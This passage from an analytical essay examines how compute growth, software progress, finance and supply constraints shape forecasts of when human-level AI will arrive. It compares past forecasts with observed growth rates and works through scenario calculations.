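Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay it to about 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so a five-year delay depends on the waits accumulating from one round to the next. Edelman and Ho also thought the waits might lengthen only half as fast as they had assumed.

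Growth since then has been faster than the argument implies. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. As an example of a long wait, Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion data centre, which Meta expected to finish in late 2029 or 2030. The site is now due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. A gigawatt site typically takes two years, which is at the short end of the range in the table.

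Investors have also sometimes committed money before seeing results. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders provided much of the money before that revenue jumped. But the argument mainly concerns projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and few of those are far enough along to test it.

### Power, memory, export rules and finance

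Investment can add compute only as fast as factories can make chips. In 2025, production was limited by advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip together, and by high-bandwidth memory, but not by the supply of processors, according to an early 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency still listed shortages of packaging and memory, along with shortages of power equipment and delays in connecting data centres to the grid, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. If these shortages persist, part of any increase in spending will raise prices instead of adding compute.

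US export rules affect who can use the chips more than how many exist. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably, but it may leave more chips for American ones. It should therefore change forecasts of when the first company will build human-level AI less than forecasts of when China will.

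Until the autumn, finance was a weaker constraint than many people had expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic's suppliers borrowed nearly $50 billion to provide it with compute. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the larger part of that debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise. Google gave similar support to loans for five data centres. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

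Epoch AI published that in August, and AI shares fell sharply in October and November. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results. Alphabet kept its 2026 budget even though its advertising revenue was growing at the slowest pace in five quarters.

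The companies have mostly kept their 2026 plans, but contracts and construction under way make plans hard to change so late in the year. Budgets for 2027 will be a better test. Epoch AI's trend points to over $1 trillion of spending by the largest cloud companies that year. Lower spending would slow the growth of the largest training runs only gradually, because companies ordered many of the chips and buildings for the next year or two before shares fell.

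### How companies divide their compute

A developer can train a larger model without buying more chips by moving chips from other work. How long it can keep doing this depends on how it divides its compute between final training runs, experiments and serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They converted each released model's training compute into dollars, using plausible rental prices and assuming chips do useful work only part of the time.

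| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. A company that copies proven methods should need fewer experiments, which may explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Chips used for experiments probably sit idle more often than chips used for final runs, so final runs may account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

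If OpenAI raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from 10% to 50%, it would get a one-time fivefold increase in training compute without any new chips, equal to one year of growth on the recent trend. But its compute for experiments would fall by nearly half, which would probably slow software progress.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Customers help pay for the next generation of chips, so moving chips from them to research could speed up research for a while but later reduce the money available for compute.

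A slowdown in total compute may not appear in training runs at first. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep final runs growing 5× a year for another one or two years by giving those runs a larger share of their chips. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would see an unbroken trend during that time, even if developers were running fewer experiments.

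## What the forecasts have in common and how to model the drivers separately

From Moravec in 1976 to the AI Futures Project in 2025, forecasters chose a trend, assumed a growth rate and extended it towards a requirement. The table compares the yearly rates they assumed with the rates that followed.

| Forecast | Trend | Growth assumed | Growth observed | Date given | Driver missed or misjudged |
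|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Price of computing | 2× | 1.4–1.6× | 1986, for the hardware | Funding |
| Moravec, 1988 | Price of computing | 1.6× | 1.6–1.8× | about 2028 | Training compute |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Price of computing | 2.3× | 1.6–1.8× | 2029 | Training compute |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs | 11.5× | 4–5× | none | Spending |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute | 2.4× | 11–12× | about 2050 | Software progress |
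| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute | 2.5× | 11–12× | 2043 | Software progress |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Effective compute | 10× | compute as assumed, software uncertain | 2027 | not yet clear |
| Todd, 2025 | Effective compute | 12× | compute about as assumed, software uncertain | about 2030 | not yet clear |
| METR's trend line, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.3–3.6× | about 10× | 2029, for month-long tasks | New uses of compute, AI's help with research |
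| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Time horizon | 6×, accelerating | 65–75% of the expected pace | 2027–28 | Experiment compute |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizon and several inputs | 4.5× | 6–10× | about 2032 | AI's help with research |

Moravec's 1988 rate and Kurzweil's 1999 rate are implied by their forecasts. Moravec expected the price of a humanlike machine to fall from $10 million before 2010 to $1,000 by 2030. Kurzweil's forecast required a $1,000 computer to go from about 10^8 operations a second in 1997 to 2 × 10^16 in 2020. For METR's line, the lower rate is the rounded figure of a doubling every seven months, and the higher rate is a doubling every 196 days.

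The forecasts were wrong for different reasons. Moravec's forecasts from 1988 onwards were right about hardware, but the capability came years after the first machines that were fast enough. Cotra was right about the largest training run but wrong about software, and Davidson adopted her view of software. The AI Futures Project modelled several inputs separately and still seems to have been off by years, because it underestimated how much AI would contribute to research.

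Dependence on hardware did not push every forecast date the same way. Kurzweil and OpenAI assumed growth that was too fast, while the rates from Cotra, Davidson and METR's original line were too slow. In most cases the forecaster had one rate badly wrong, often the one with the least evidence behind it. Scott Alexander similarly concluded in Astral Codex Ten that a single bad estimate spoiled Cotra's model, which was otherwise close.

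Forecasters who avoided compute trends have not clearly done better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists the median dates from several other models. Two are after 2100, and one, from a model that tried to extrapolate research insights, is after 3000. Nobody can score those dates yet, but they look much less plausible now than Cotra's.

### How much computing power explains

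Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how closely performance followed computing power in five fields by fitting a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. Elo is the rating scale for chess and Go players.

| Field | Data | Gain from 10× the computing power | Variation explained |
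|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts | 18–22 observations for each forecast length | about 0.3°F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 programs | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 observations from BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

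In every field, steady gains took exponentially growing computing power. Chess programs used 0.14 orders of magnitude more computing power each year. At 242 points per order of magnitude, this growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points they gained annually. Moravec's older chess figures imply a similar 270 points per order of magnitude.

The protein and oil results are weaker than their percentages suggest. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable compute figures for only five programs. For oil, they dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. They removed the time trend from BP's results to account for easy wells running out, so the 85% applies only to the remaining variation.

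A more general problem is that algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, so a line fitted to computing power alone will also include the effect of anything else that rose at the same time. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Better algorithms clearly mattered a great deal, yet the fit leaves only 12% of the variation for them to explain.

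Thompson and colleagues defend the claim that more computing caused the improvement by citing experiments within each field. The US weather service, for example, tests whether a forecast improves when its computation runs longer than the schedule allows. Such tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but they do not measure how much of the past improvement it produced.

AI Impacts once estimated, with low confidence, that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware to progress in computing tasks. That would put hardware's share of their combined contribution between half and two-thirds.

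Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, included researchers in the calculation. Their model is a standard one in economics:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the stock of computing power, L the number of people in relevant jobs and A a measure of productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on research spending rather than fitting them to AI progress. Research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on staff, and in this model that share equals the exponent on labour. With an exponent of 0.2 on computing, a doubling of computing every two years doubles output every ten, which is roughly how fast AI papers and patents have grown. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk think AI's share of all computing has risen, and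 note that Nvidia's revenue went from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

An input with a small exponent can still account for most of the growth if it grows far faster than the other inputs. This is why Douglas and Verstyuk can call Moore's law the dominant factor while giving labour four times the weight. Their weights may not hold for leading AI developers, which spend billions of dollars a year on compute.

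### What researchers think

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked AI researchers to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if there had been less of one input. In 2016, each question drew between 59 and 71 answers. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, who each saw a random selection of questions.

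| Change to the past | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much algorithmic progress | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

Hardware came first or joint first in both years, but its question described a bigger cut than the funding and researcher questions did. If the cost of computing fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold, computing would be four times as expensive, whereas the other two questions only halved the input. The 2016 wording also included a worked example in which the answer for hardware was 75%, which may have raised the answers.

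The survey answers are hard to reconcile with a model in which progress is the sum of each input's contribution. In that model, halving every contribution would halve progress, so the losses from hardware and algorithms together could not exceed 50%. The 2022 medians for those two losses total 110%. Respondents may have thought that each input is worth little without the other, or they may have misread the question.

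The 2023 survey of 2,778 people gives some evidence that respondents misread the question, since Grace and colleagues found far more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected. Hardware again had the largest effect, while algorithms dropped to the bottom alongside researcher effort. Grace and colleagues concluded that the fairly even spread of effects counts against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

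In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked experts what would happen if every researcher had unlimited compute, and most expected progress to speed up by at least half. In a CSET survey, researchers named talent more often than compute as the limit on their choice of projects, and they rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. But most AI researchers do not train the largest models, so their constraints may differ from those of the leading companies.

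### Why the drivers move together

The idea of modelling the inputs separately is at least a decade old. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that a rigorous model needs to include the effort of algorithm designers as well as hardware, perhaps measured in quality-adjusted research years. Many later forecasters instead multiplied the inputs into one total. *GATE* uses such a total, effective compute, because a single measure is easier to handle, but one cannot tell from the total which driver produced a given gain, or what would happen to the others if one of them slowed.

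The drivers would probably slow together, because each one partly funds or supplies the next. Better algorithms depend on experiments, spending follows the results of earlier models, and training data increasingly comes from the developers' own largest models.

Labour is tied to compute too. Whitfill and colleagues point out that if growth in staff slows along with growth in compute, their simple equation gives the right answer even though it leaves out labour. The two could plausibly slow together, since the same budgets pay for both.

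The AI Futures Project has shown how much such links can matter. When it replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland's central date for a superhuman coder became five years later. About one year of the change came from including experiment compute, which the old model had ignored, and another from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. About two came from giving AI a smaller role in research before it could automate coding. The old model had assumed that software never gets harder to improve, so a lasting twofold speed-up of research would have permanently doubled the rate of software progress. The remaining year came from updated estimates of the other inputs.

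### One gap, four dates

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times (six orders of magnitude) more effective compute than developers had at the end of 2026. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and software 3×, they add 0.70 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap closes in 5.1 years. If compute growth drops to 2.5×, the recent growth rate of chip sales, the date depends on how the rate of software progress changes in response.

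| Case | Compute | Software | Orders per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5× | 3× | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| Compute slows, software is unaffected | 2.5× | 3× | 0.88 | 6.9 |
| Compute slows, software slows in proportion | 2.5× | 1.9× | 0.67 | 9.0 |
| Compute slows, AI speeds up software | 2.5× | 10× | 1.40 | 4.3 |

The proportional case follows Whitfill and colleagues, who treat experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. Compute growth of 2.5× a year is 57% of 5× on a logarithmic scale, so software progresses at 57% of its previous pace. The same slowdown in chips then causes a delay of nearly four years instead of less than two. If researchers and experiments matter equally, and the research workforce keeps growing as before, the gap closes in 7.8 years.

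The last case has the earliest date even though compute has slowed. Measured in orders of magnitude, software progress of 10× a year is about 2.1 times as fast as 3× a year. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, reaching the faster rate takes more than four times as much research labour.

Compute growth may not drop all at once, since developers can give final training runs a larger share of their chips for a while. If they kept those runs growing 5× for two more years and software were unaffected, the gap would close in 6.2 years instead of 6.9. But developers would take some of the extra chips from experiments, which makes an effect on software more likely.

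### Telling the cases apart

It would take a while to tell these cases apart from test scores. After one year, effective compute would have grown 15× if both trends continued, 7.5× if only compute slowed, 4.7× if software slowed with it and 25× if AI sped software up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rises 0.454% for each 1% increase in effective compute, which implies that the horizon would have grown between 2× and 4.3×. The highest and lowest cases differ by a factor of about two, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spanned a factor of 12. All four cases fall short of the roughly tenfold yearly growth in METR's latest results, so the relation between effective compute and time horizon may have changed too.

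People who agree about the next few months of AI progress can disagree by almost a decade about what follows. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in spring 2026 experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be between three and three and a half hours, but their median dates for an eight-hour horizon were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later.

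Measuring the inputs would help more. Chip sales and companies' total compute would show a slowdown before training runs did. Developers could also publish how well each year's methods work at the previous year's scale, as Davidson has asked them to do. After a year, the software gain would be about 1.9×, 3× or 10×, depending on the case, and a controlled test could easily tell these apart. Published estimates can't, because Epoch AI's range runs from 2× to 50× a year.

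It is harder to tell whether software progress depends on experiment compute, because compute has grown throughout the period researchers have studied. One possible test is to compare developers. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than OpenAI's, so if software progress does depend on experiment compute, Anthropic's software should be improving faster too. Comparing two companies that differ in many other ways would not settle the question, but records from several developers over a few years might. A company could also give some research teams a fixed allowance of chips and see how much their progress slows.

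A trial in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, repeated every few months, would be a useful measure of AI's own contribution. The wide gap between the coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and the uplift that METR measured suggests that staff estimates are a poor substitute.

Revenue also deserves more attention because it helps pay for chips. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmark scores in 2025 but underestimated growth in AI revenue. Someone who checked only the benchmarks would have missed a sign that spending could keep rising.

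### What a forecast should report

A sound forecast gives a range of growth rates for each driver, with probabilities, and lets those rates change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does part of this. It projects that training compute will grow 2.5× a year on average over the next decade, down from 4.5×, in both its lower and higher scenarios. Total AI research effort grows at least 12× a year in the lower scenario and at least 50× in the higher one, so the difference comes entirely from drivers other than training compute. A forecast's ranges should also be wider than the available studies suggest, as Cotra's experience with software showed.

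The forecaster should also state how strongly the drivers are correlated. Suppose compute and software each add 0.55 orders of magnitude a year on average, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.25. The median time to close a gap of six orders is about 5.5 years whether or not the two are correlated. If they are independent, about one outcome in 40 takes longer than 11.4 years. With a correlation of 0.7, about one in 40 takes longer than 16 years. Treating correlated drivers as independent therefore doesn't change the median date, but it substantially understates the risk of a long delay.

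The AI Futures Project built some links of this kind into its December 2025 model, between the inputs that govern coding ability and those that govern research taste. AI's speed-up of research accelerated at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which AI automated coding in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure that early dates and fast acceleration go together, because far more chips would be available if a breakthrough came late.

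Finally, the forecast should show how the date changes if one driver stops. In the example, if compute stopped growing now and software kept improving 3× a year, the gap would take 12.6 years to close. If AI kept software improving 10× a year on a fixed stock of chips, it would take 6 years. If software progress depends on growing experiment compute, it would slow so much that the gap would effectively never close. If software stopped improving instead, compute growth alone would close the gap in 8.6 years at 5× a year, or about 15 years at 2.5×.
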